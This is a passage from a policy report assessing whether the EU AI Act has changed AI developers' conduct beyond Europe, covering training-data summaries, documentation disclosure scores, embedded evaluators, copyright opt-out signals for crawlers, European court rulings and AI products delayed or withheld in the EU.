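The summaries are the clearest change in public documentation that we can attribute to the EU. None of the six leading developers seems to have published one before 2026. American publication duties might lead a company to write about its training data, but they wouldn't lead it to use the Commission's template. The timing also suggests that the prospect of fines mattered more than the duty itself. Maynard's dataset had no summaries from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI when it was last updated, although Anthropic was already selling Fable 5. This evidence is weakened by the fact that summaries are hard to find, so Maynard may have missed some.

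Signing the Code made no visible difference to the summaries' grades. Meta refused to sign, and xAI did not sign the transparency chapter, but both have published summaries with grades close to those of the signatories Anthropic and OpenAI. We would expect this, since the duty to publish a summary comes from the Act, not the Code.

All 46 models on the list of missing summaries belong to companies that have signed the Code in full, more likely because the lab has checked signatories more thoroughly than because they comply less often. In August the lab reported finding no summaries from Alibaba or Moonshot, yet neither company is on the list. At least one listed model, WRITER's Palmyra X5, came out before August 2025, so its developer may have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

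Developers and the lab may also disagree about how many models one summary can cover. Google publishes a single document for a family of models, so it may believe it has already covered some of the 14 models. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab accepts that OpenAI might not need a separate one for Sol if it built Sol from Luna and the two do not differ significantly.

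The lab has found Anthropic's summaries for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and the models that followed, but not for six earlier models, from Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.6, all released after the duty began. Anthropic seems to have started with newer models and not gone back to the older ones. Microsoft, by contrast, has published summaries for models as old as Phi-1, from 2023.

The effect is global in the sense that anyone can read these summaries, and they describe models that the companies sell worldwide, such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3 Pro. But some developers publish them where few people outside Europe would look. OpenAI puts its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation, so someone who reads that documentation before choosing a model would probably never see them. Google, Anthropic and Mistral have dedicated pages, which the lab's researchers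 say they found largely by accident.

### How much detail the summaries give

Blankvoort and colleagues designed the grading system, which divides the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gives a contact address, and scores each one 0, 0.5 or 1. More important checks carry more weight. The transparency grade combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while the usefulness grade reflects how easily people can find, open and understand the document. One researcher scored each summary, and another verified the scores.

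The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest of the five graded in January, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's summary for Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered one question about training data only by stating that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Bria AI scored 87% and 95%, partly because it trains only on licensed data and had less to disclose. The grades therefore measure how well a developer completed the form, and a company with a complicated mix of data must do more work for the same grade.

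That may explain some of the gap between small and large developers, but the omissions in the large developers' summaries are fairly basic. In August, the AI Accountability Lab reported that:

- no developer named the websites it had crawled, although the template has a field for them;
- most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but not which version, so readers can't tell which pages the model was trained on;
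- Mistral and some others did not identify their crawlers, which website owners need to know if they want to block them;
- Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content.

The lab concluded that most developers were doing only enough to meet the formal requirements. It campaigns for fuller disclosure and wrote the grading criteria itself, so another assessor might be more generous. Still, the website names are missing whatever criteria are used, and they would be among the most useful details for copyright holders.

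As predicted earlier, developers have written roughly as little as the template allows, and some have written less. Summaries are more informative when companies write one for each model, as Anthropic and Mistral do. The lab found important differences between models in the same family, which Google's single documents would not show.

### How much of the documentation form is public

The completed forms are confidential, but researchers can check how much of the same information developers publish voluntarily. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues did this in *MÖVE* (2026) for a benchmark meant to help German public authorities choose language models. They turned the form into 20 questions and added one on whether the developer had signed the Code. For each of 39 models, two team members searched the developer's website, model cards and technical papers. They gave 2 points for clear information,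 1 for partial information and 0 for none, for a maximum score of 42.

The average was 26.9. Nearly all the developers explained what their model was and how they had designed it, but very few disclosed the resources they had used. For 33 of the 39 models, the developers disclosed nothing about energy consumption. Only seven models came with full documentation of how the developer had selected and prepared the data.

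Eighteen of the models came from four signatories: Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. These models averaged 27.6 points, compared with 26.3 for the other 21. The table gives the average score in five areas, as a percentage of the points available.

| Area | All models | Signatories | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and properties | 97.0% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Distribution and access | 81.2% | 76.8% | 84.9% |
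| Use and deployment | 54.3% | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Training and data | 48.4% | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Computing power and energy | 11.5% | 5.6% | 16.7% |

Dalerci and colleagues attribute the signatories' small lead almost entirely to information on use and deployment, such as rules on acceptable use. But signatories automatically get 2 of the 42 points for having signed, which is more than their 1.3-point lead. On the remaining questions, which cover what developers tell the public about their models, the signatories average 25.6 points, slightly less than the others' 26.3.

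Signatories and non-signatories release different kinds of models, so the difference in what they disclose doesn't mean that signing makes companies more secretive. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and see how large it is and how it works, so releasing one reveals much of this information. The non-signatories in the sample include more research laboratories and small groups that adapt other people's models, and they more often release weights. The signatories are mostly companies that sell access to their models, and they need published rules on acceptable use to manage their customers, whatever the EU requires.

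A fair comparison would treat open-weight models and commercial services separately. It would also need newer models, because many of the 39, including GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3, came out before the duties began.

One of the Apertus models scored highest, with 38 points. Its Swiss developers designed it explicitly with the AI Act in mind, which shows that a developer outside the EU can treat the rules as a reason to be open. But the Swiss AI Initiative is a research project and has fewer trade secrets to protect than OpenAI. European models averaged 25.6 points, the same as Chinese models and less than the American average of 28.4.

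### System cards before August 2025 and since

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of a yearly study at Stanford and other universities, provides the most detailed baseline for the larger companies. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how they built their flagship model, the model itself and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37.

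The researchers published the results in December 2025, but all 13 models, including Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, came out before August, so the fall was not a response to the EU rules. Part of it reflects a stricter test, because the researchers had made several indicators more demanding, but part also reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, down from 74% a year earlier.

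The table shows what seven of the companies disclosed about those models. The percentages are shares of the indicators on each subject.

| Company and model | How it acquired data | Computing power and environmental impact | Risks | Names outside risk evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 60% | Yes |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% | 60% | Yes |
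| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 11% | 20% | No |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 22% | 20% | No |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | No |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 11% | 0% | No |

Before the duties began, Anthropic and OpenAI were already fairly open about risks and outside testing but disclosed almost nothing about computing power. Only four of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Apart from IBM, Meta was the only large American technology company in the index to publish anything on environmental impact. It estimated that training Llama 4 produced 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

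Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes numerical results for harmful manipulation, a risk the company's framework did not cover when it released Claude 4. Anthropic has now also published a summary of the content used to train these models. The AI Accountability Lab graded the summary C for transparency and D+ for usefulness. The EU asks for both kinds of information, but Anthropic had to publish only the summary.

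No EU rule would produce a similar change for computing power or energy, because developers record both in the documentation form and neither appears in the template. IBM's score shows that a company can publish this information and stay in business, but IBM said it spent only about $10 million on its model. A company that spends hundreds of millions has more reason to hide its methods from competitors. Wan and colleagues doubt that market forces will make companies more open on many of these subjects, which suggests that disclosure would depend on a legal duty to publish.

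IBM also shows that general openness is not the same as EU compliance. It scored 95 out of 100, the index's highest score ever, and has signed the Code, yet the lab has found no training-content summary for any of IBM's newer Granite models. IBM may have published the same facts elsewhere in another format, which would help a determined reader but would not satisfy the Act.

Signatories also did slightly better than other companies in this index, and again the difference came mostly from information about how customers may use a model. IBM and WRITER account for much of the lead. Both companies sell mainly to businesses, which often want documentation before they buy. The other five signatories average about 38% across the index's main subjects, against 33% for the six remaining companies (including xAI, which signed one chapter). The five companies with open-weight models also outscored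 the eight without, although Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were in the bottom half. With only 13 companies, we can't separate the effect of signing from the effects of customers and release strategy.

### Outside and embedded evaluators

The Code's rules on outside evaluation could also add to what the public learns, because evaluators may publish their findings. Signatories must give enough independent researchers free access to their most advanced models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They are exempt if a similarly safe model is already available to researchers. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must also publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not take legal action against those who test in good faith. Evaluators should normally be able to publish within 30 business days, though a company can ask for longer if publication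 would create serious risks.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since let some evaluators work much more closely with them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

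Both announcements came within four months of the start of EU enforcement, so the companies may have been influenced by the AI Office. But the Code does not require them to place evaluators inside the company. A signatory can meet its terms by giving outsiders access to a model for a few weeks, which several developers did before the Code existed. The arrangements are therefore weak evidence of EU influence, though the public could learn more from them than from most of the documents the EU requires. An evaluator with access to a company's staff and internal records can check whether its system card is accurate, which is often impossible for someone who can only query the finished model.

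### How often developers mention the AI Act

In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched the description pages, or "cards", of all public models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face for the EU AI Act's name or number. Two people classified every match by hand. Of more than 4.2 million cards, only 1,394 (0.033%) mentioned the Act.

Most of these mentions declared in a sentence or two that the model complied or that users were responsible for complying, and few explained how. Nine cards claimed that the law did not apply, and one developer mistook the Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23 operations for part of the Act. The researchers also searched discussions between users and found 15 that alleged a breach, ten of them by the same person.

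The tiny percentage is weak evidence about the companies the EU most wants to influence. Most of the models on Hugging Face are small or are versions of someone else's model, and their owners have few or no duties under Article 53. A developer can also follow the rules without naming them. Microsoft's Phi-4 data summary did not mention the Act and was in a separate file, so this search would have missed it. The study does show that the law has not yet led the many people who share models to document them routinely, as some supporters of the Brussels effect might have hoped it would. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues contrast this with the GDPR, for which compliance statements are common.

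Tao and colleagues' study of chatbot privacy policies suggests the same contrast. It examined 3,463 changes that 11 AI companies had made up to August 2025. Only Mistral, a French company, referred to the AI Act, in a supplementary document on how it and its customers divide their legal responsibilities. Terms from the GDPR were much more common. Five companies, including DeepSeek, named a "data controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides how to use personal data.

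The study ended the month the model duties began, and the Act does not require companies to mention it in a privacy policy, so we shouldn't conclude much from its absence there. The GDPR's history also suggests that companies react more to regulators than to a law's start date. OpenAI explained its legal grounds for using personal data a month after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, and xAI added a section for Europe about three months after the Irish regulator took X to court. Some companies have since replaced the names of particular laws with phrases like "applicable laws", which lets them use one text in many countries. If they do the same with the AI Act, counting mentions of it will become an even poorer way to measure its influence.

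## Whether copyright duties changed how developers collect training data

The copyright duty applies earlier in a model's development than the documentation duties, because it governs which pages a developer may copy before training starts. In 2023, two years before the duty took effect, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all gave websites worldwide a way to refuse AI training. In October 2026, these three companies and Anthropic announced a shared opt-out signal that also applies worldwide. Honouring it is voluntary for now, but the EU Code may eventually require them to do so.

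### The mining exception and rights reservations

A developer has to copy a web page before training a model on it, and EU law normally gives rightsholders the exclusive right to make copies. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) quotes the directive's broad definition, which covers "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form".

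The exception applies only if the developer has lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not reserved the right to mine it. For works that are publicly available online, a rightsholder can reserve that right by machine-readable means, and a developer then needs permission, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). If the rightsholder has not reserved the right, a developer with lawful access may mine the work without asking or paying.

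The opt-out default suits developers, who would otherwise have to license every page. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) describes a trade-off in which easier access for developers means smaller direct benefits for data owners. Biga still supports the opt-out, provided that reservations are standardised and machine-readable.

What counts as machine-readable isn't settled. A robots.txt file does, but a German court has also accepted a reservation in ordinary language, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft* (2025) explains. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Szpunar thinks that even a sentence in a website's terms of use might be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it. Language models are good at reading terms of use, so on this view more reservations become valid as the technology improves, even if websites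 change nothing.

### What the Code requires of signatories

The Code's copyright chapter turns the general duty into specific promises, starting with a written copyright policy. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* calls this "a fairly loose requirement" because the Code doesn't prescribe what else the policy must contain and only encourages signatories to publish a summary.

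The promises about crawling are more demanding. According to the European Commission's reply to Parliament, signatories must obey the current robots.txt and any later version that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, shows to be workable for both developers and rightsholders. They must also honour other protocols that an international or European standards body has adopted or an EU-level process has identified.

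A developer could fairly easily apply the promises on infringing output and complaints only in Europe, by filtering output based on the user's location and answering complaints only from Europeans. Promises about crawling are harder to limit to Europe, because the same training data goes into the model that everyone uses.

### Whether the duty covers training outside Europe

Most of the largest developers are American and can do all their copying and training in the United States. Quintais (2025) points out in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* that training is subject to the copyright law of the place where it happens, whereas the AI Act regulates any model available to users in the EU. A developer that crawled and trained entirely in Virginia could adopt a policy of complying with EU copyright law and then argue that the policy imposed no obligations on it there.

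Recital 106, part of the AI Act's introductory text, implies that providers must follow EU copyright rules even if they did all their training outside the EU, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025). The recital is meant to stop companies from gaining an advantage over European competitors by training wherever copyright law is weakest.

Lawyers have raised two objections. First, recitals can help courts interpret a law but aren't binding, as *All AIs on the EU* (2025) explains, and the binding text of Article 53 doesn't mention where training takes place. Second, copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where a model is trained governs that training, even if the developer later releases the model in Europe.

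The EU could answer that Article 53 only sets a condition for selling models in Europe and does not apply EU copyright law in Virginia. That defence seems reasonable, but it would leave rightsholders dependent on the AI Office. The office could fine a developer for lacking a proper copyright policy, while a French photographer might still have no copyright claim over copies the developer made in the United States.

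The dispute matters less for signatories because their promise to use crawlers that respect robots.txt, as the Commission describes it, has no exception for American websites or servers. Meta didn't sign, so it has more to gain from a narrow reading of the Act.

It is still unsettled which law applies to AI models sold in the EU. ActuIA's *The CSPLA launches a mission on the applicable law for AI models* reports that the CSPLA, the French copyright council, asked two experts to study the question. Szpunar discusses training outside the EU, but in a part of his opinion that he considers hypothetical, and he warns that some of his views there are provisional. If the judges take his advice and decline to answer the questions on training, their judgment will probably leave the matter open.

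### Honouring reservations only for Europe

A developer that obeyed copyright reservations only on European websites could still train a single model, but it would have to decide which websites or works count as European.

The simplest way to identify European publishers is by domain, for example by obeying reservations on addresses that end in .fr or .de, but this would miss the many that use .com. Sorting by server location is no better, because large websites keep copies of their pages on servers around the world. A crawler in Virginia that requests a page from a Paris newspaper may well receive it from a server in Virginia.

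Sorting by rightsholder would best fit the law's purpose, but it is also the most expensive option. An American news site may carry a French agency's photographs, and a crawler cannot reliably tell who owns each one. Ownership is also the wrong test for ordinary copyright, because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires the EU to give foreign authors the protection it gives its own. A novelist in Ohio can therefore reserve rights under EU law just as a novelist in Lyon can.

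A single worldwide setting avoids this sorting, but the developer loses more data. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of every 100 pages a developer wants carry a reservation, and that 5 of those 20 are European. A developer that obeys every reservation loses all 20 pages. With a perfect European filter it would lose only 5, and with a cautious one that treated doubtful cases as European, it might lose 10. The worldwide setting is cheaper than the cautious filter if the 10 extra pages lost are worth less than the cost of building the filter and the legal risk of relying on it.

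That could change as more websites opt out. If 60 of every 100 pages carried reservations, in the same proportions, the cautious filter would save 30 pages for about the same engineering cost. Easier opt-outs therefore strengthen the incentive to treat Europe separately, unless American law or public pressure protects the other websites too.

Google has already made a comparable choice in response to a UK order. The country's competition authority required it to let websites keep their pages out of AI-generated search results, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. Google planned to test the new control with a few British site owners and then offer it globally, according to Engadget's *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results*. Bradford's theory predicts this kind of spread, although this rule came from the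 UK rather than the EU.

### What developers say about their crawlers

Before August 2025, each developer had its own way for websites to limit AI use of their pages. OpenAI announced in August 2023 that websites could block GPTBot, its training crawler. The following month, Google introduced Google-Extended, a name that websites can list in their robots.txt files to stop Google from training Gemini on their pages while still letting it crawl them for search. Microsoft introduced page tags for limiting AI use that same year, and websites could also block Anthropic's ClaudeBot by name.

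These dates support the view that developers were already moving this way, but they don't rule out European influence. The directive that created the right to opt out dates from 2019, so developers may have had older EU law in mind. They were also facing complaints and lawsuits from American publishers and authors.

The main change since the duty began came on 30 October 2026, with a shared signal that websites can use to opt out of AI training. According to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026), a website adds an entry to its robots.txt file for a purpose, `__usage_ai-training`, rather than for a named crawler, and lists the pages it wants to exclude or allow. Any participating developer can read the same entry, so websites no longer have to keep up with a growing list of crawlers.

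| Developer | Control before August 2025 | Plan for the shared signal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot, which websites can block | "In the coming months"; existing controls remain |
| Google | Google-Extended | Early 2027 |
| Microsoft | NoArchive and NoCache page tags | From 1 February 2027; drops the old tags after 1 March |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot, which websites can block | Has started work; no date |

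None of the four had switched the signal on when they announced it. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls it a "voluntary effort". Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that the IETF had begun work on such preferences nearly two years earlier. Experts were still drafting the EU Code at that time.

Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote the specification and submitted it to the IETF as a draft. If the IETF adopts it as a standard, the EU Code would probably require all four companies to honour it, since they have all signed the Code. Companies that expect this have a good reason to help write the standard and to make it one they can apply everywhere.

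The draft may also be narrower than EU law. Many websites forbid all crawling in their robots.txt files. Kessler (2026), in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, explains that under the draft this does not count as an objection to training, because only an entry for the new signal counts. A signatory's crawler still has to stay off such a website, but a developer that obtained the same pages from someone else's archive could argue that the publisher had never objected to training. A European court might well treat the original instruction as a reservation of rights.

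Opting out can also reduce the number of visitors to a website. Google plans to treat the shared signal as a Google-Extended block unless the site's owner specifies otherwise, and that block also keeps the site's pages out of Gemini answers that draw on the web. Some publishers who object to training may therefore decide not to use the signal.

Meta and Mistral were not among the four. Meta has had a crawler for AI training, Meta-ExternalAgent, since 2024, and websites can block it by name. Mistral promised to obey robots.txt when it signed the Code, but as of August it had not named its crawlers in its training-content summaries.

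Promises about crawlers are easier to find than evidence that companies keep them. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that crawlers from the four companies made roughly 1 billion requests in 30 days. That total does not show how many of the requests went to pages that were off limits.

Researchers could test the copyright duty's effect directly by putting the same rights reservation on similar European and American websites and checking the server logs. If a training crawler avoided only the European sites, its developer would be complying just for the EU. Comparing logs from before and after August 2025 could also show whether the duty had changed crawlers' behaviour.

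This test would work for GPTBot but not for Google-Extended. Google crawls the page for search anyway, so the log looks the same whether or not Google later trains on the page. The shared signal has a similar weakness when a company crawls for several purposes at once, because it governs what the company does with a page after crawling it. As developers adopt the signal, outsiders may find it harder to check compliance and have to rely more on regulators who can see the training data.

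### The Commission's list of accepted opt-outs

Signatories have promised to honour protocols other than robots.txt, but they can't easily do so until someone decides which ones qualify. The Commission began consulting on this in December 2025, with help from the EU Intellectual Property Office. The Commission wanted to identify opt-out methods that were technically practical and already widely used across the cultural sectors, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. The consultation closed on 23 January 2026.

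In mid-2026, the Commission told Parliament that it was still working towards agreement on a list of protocols. Until the list is agreed, two signatories could honour different sets of protocols and both plausibly claim to follow the Code.

Robots.txt protects a location on the web, so if someone copies a photographer's picture to another website, the photographer's reservation does not cover the copy. A longer list of similar protocols would not solve this problem. The Commission has therefore studied a central registry that would identify works by digital fingerprints, which software computes from the content. A developer could check its training data against the registry and remove matching works, regardless of where it had found them.

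A registry would make worldwide adoption more likely in one respect, because a fingerprint would protect a European photograph even on an American website. But it would also give developers a list of the works whose owners had opted out under EU law, which would make it easier to exclude only those works.

The underlying law may also change. Parliament told the Commission in March 2026 that the existing framework was insufficient, and the Commission is reviewing the 2019 directive, including the mining exception. Developers that expect stricter rules have some reason to settle on a common opt-out now.

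### Court rulings in Europe and the United States

Court cases could affect training data more than the Code does, because a court can find that a model itself infringes copyright. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI, and in November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs. The court treated the memorised text as a copy inside the model and held that the text and data mining exception did not cover it.

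The English High Court had taken a different view a week earlier in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Mondaq's *AI Legal Watch November 2025* (2025) reports that the court ruled the model's weights were "not themselves an infringing copy", so it rejected a claim based on importing a model trained abroad. Hacker (2026), in *AI in EU Law*, describes the two rulings as divergent.

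Under the Munich approach, if a model contains copies of protected works, a developer that distributes it in Germany may be making or supplying copies there, wherever it trained the model. A filter for German users wouldn't remove the copies, so the developer would have to change the training data or the model, which would affect users everywhere. The ruling came from a court of first instance, so developers can't yet assume that its approach will apply across the EU.

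*Like Company v Google* is the Court of Justice's first generative AI case. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reused its articles. Its main example is a report about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), Gemini's summary included the dimensions of a pool that the article had never mentioned.

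Advocate General Szpunar, whose role is to recommend a solution to the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He advised them not to answer the two questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the articles. He added that the mining exception generally permits training anyway, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The opinion isn't binding, and the judges have not yet ruled.

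Szpunar's view would confirm the opt-out system. Developers could train on European works without a licence as long as they avoided obviously illegal sources, did not break technical protections and respected rightsholders' reservations. He points to the training-content summaries as a way for rightsholders to check whether developers meet these conditions, but the summaries are not much help while developers leave out the websites they crawled.

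Szpunar was stricter about chatbots that fetch news articles to answer a question. He thinks a chatbot can infringe publishers' rights if it gets around a paywall, or if its answer follows an article's wording so closely that nobody needs to read the original. In his view, the provider is responsible if such infringement is part of its business model or if it has no credible measures to prevent it. This reading would give the Code's commitment on infringing outputs more legal weight. But only press publishers established in the EU hold this right, so a company could respond with a filter for European news sites.

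American law gives developers less reason to respect reservations. Its fair use doctrine allows some copying without permission, and in June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's use of books to train their models was fair use. If training is fair use, a developer doesn't need the rightsholder's consent, and a reservation alone doesn't change that. A company confident of this defence would gain from limiting its European copyright policy to Europe.

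But the rulings were narrower than that. The judge in Meta's case said that training without permission would often be illegal and that the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments. The judge in Anthropic's case did not excuse its use of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle those claims. American law therefore discourages developers from using illegal sources, as the Code does, and the settlement is much larger than any payment yet made under the AI Act. If developers now avoid pirate libraries worldwide, we can't credit the EU with most of the change.

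### The AI Office's copyright questions

In late August 2026, a few weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office chose developers that had not published a training-content summary or had not answered its earlier informal questions about copyright. The Commission did not name the companies, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

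The requests are therefore not evidence that the Commission had caught crawlers ignoring reservations. A company that had published a summary and answered the informal questions might not have received a request, even if its summary contained very little about its crawling. The requests could still produce information outsiders lack, such as which protocols a company's crawlers obey and whether the company treats American websites differently from European ones.

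## Models and features withheld from or altered for the EU

Companies have kept some AI products out of the EU, released others late and switched off features for European users. Outsiders can notice these differences more easily than differences in how crawlers treat European websites. They are also more direct evidence against worldwide adoption than anything in the companies' documents. But most of the known cases seem to result from data protection law or the order in which companies launch products. No developer appears to have publicly said that it held back a particular model because of the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

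### How often companies delay or withhold models

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by GovAI researchers, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It reports that the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

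The researchers then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each of 68 cases, a total that seems to count EU and UK cases separately. They attributed 56 mainly to regulation, with data protection the main regulatory barrier. They attributed nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The researchers call the attributions to regulation tentative.

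Delays have become rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. The EU's duties for these models had applied since August 2025, so if those duties were keeping models out of Europe, we would expect delays and withholding to have become more common. The researchers suggest that the companies now have more mature compliance departments and more reason to sell widely, and that regulators have clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

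These figures stop before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Figueiredo (2026) reports that the researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later. The figures also count models, whereas most of the cases from the second half of 2026 concern features and agents (products that carry out tasks on a user's behalf).

### Four kinds of response

In July 2024, Meta announced a version of Llama, its family of downloadable models, that would handle images, video and audio as well as text. According to Space War, the company said it would not release the model in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

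Late release is more common. OpenAI extended Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to the UK, Canada, Japan and several other countries on 21 February 2025, and to the EU on 13 March, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025). Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, reached Europe nine months after the United States, and by April 2025 they were available in only eight member states, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.

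The personal agents that three American companies launched in autumn 2026 were also late:

- OpenAI left individual subscribers in Europe out of the September launch of its Dots, as Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026) explains.
- Meta's Muse started in the United States that same month and reached the EU in December, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026).
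- Anthropic had still not offered Claude Duet to European consumers in early December, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*.

Some companies release a reduced version instead. When Meta launched its chatbot, Meta AI, in the EU in March 2025, it offered only text chat in six languages, while American users had more features. McKay adds in *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities* that Meta had not trained it on EU users' data. OpenAI made a smaller change to Codex, its coding agent, in June 2026. It extended several features to Europe but left personalised memory off by default, according to Fla in *Codex expands app features in the EEA, UK, and Switzerland*. Europeans can turn it on.

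Licence terms can exclude EU users even when anyone can download the files. Meta's acceptable use policies for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 deny people living in the EU, and companies based there, the right to use the multimodal models. The restriction doesn't apply to end users of other companies' products that contain the models. For example, a firm in Paris can't build on Llama 4, but its employees can use an American product that contains it.

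This exception lets the model into Europe inside other companies' products, so the terms may not count as a clear exclusion of the EU market under the AI Act. The clause stops European firms from building on the model, but it may not exempt Meta from the Act.

### Working out which law caused a delay

Companies' own explanations for delaying or withholding products in the EU are weak evidence, and the circumstances of a launch are often more informative. A company that opposes a law gains from blaming it, and one negotiating with a regulator may prefer to say nothing. According to CEPA, many European policymakers believe American companies slow their launches to make a political point, while the companies insist they are being prudent.

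Whether a delay also affected the UK and Switzerland can help explain its cause. Neither country is covered by the AI Act or the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that sets extra rules for the largest digital platforms. But the UK has kept data protection rules much like the EU's, so a delay that also affects the UK suggests data protection or an ordinary staged launch. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's video generator, Sora, was unavailable in both the EU and the UK in January 2025. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a company may group European countries together for convenience. OpenAI released Operator early in the UK but delayed it in Switzerland as well as the EU.

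Withholding an app from the EU doesn't avoid the duties that apply to its model if European programmers can already use that model. In 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on its website 71 days later in the EU than in the United States, but gave programmers in both places access at the same time. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* identifies this website delay as the only time Europeans had to wait for the most capable model then available.

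Dates and technical details can help narrow down why a company withheld a model. The model duties did not apply until August 2025, so they could affect earlier launches only if companies were anticipating them. They also cover both text and image models, so they don't explain why a company would release one and withhold the other. An objection from privacy regulators could explain this, since it may concern a particular set of photographs or posts.

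The table applies these clues to cases from 2024 onwards. The causes are inferences unless the company named one. A dash means the source gives no reason from the company.

| Product and first launch | Response | Delay in the EU | Reason the company gave | Most likely cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, 2023 | Delayed, then reduced | 18 months | – | Data protection | TechRepublic; McKay |
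| Claude 3 Opus website, March 2024 | Delayed | 71 days | – | Data protection or launch order | *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* |
| Google AI Overviews, May 2024 | Delayed | 9 months in eight countries, longer in the rest | – | Unclear; possibly the DMA or data protection | TechRepublic; CEPA |
| Multimodal Llama, announced July 2024 | Withheld, then excluded by licence | No end date | GDPR | Data protection | Space War |
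| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Delayed | Until about April 2025 | DMA | DMA | TechRepublic |
| Sora, late 2024 | Delayed | Still missing on 20 January 2025 | – | Data protection or launch order | Fortune |
| Operator, early 2025 | Delayed | 20 days after the UK | – | Unclear | The Decoder |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Excluded by licence | No end date | – | Data protection | TechRepublic |
| Codex memory, reached the EU in June 2026 | Delayed, then off by default | Unknown | – | Data protection | Fla |
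| Mythos, early 2026 | Restricted everywhere | None specific to the EU | Cybersecurity | The developer's own safety policy | *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* |
| Muse, 8 September 2026 | Delayed | 90 days | – | Launch order | iTouch.hu |
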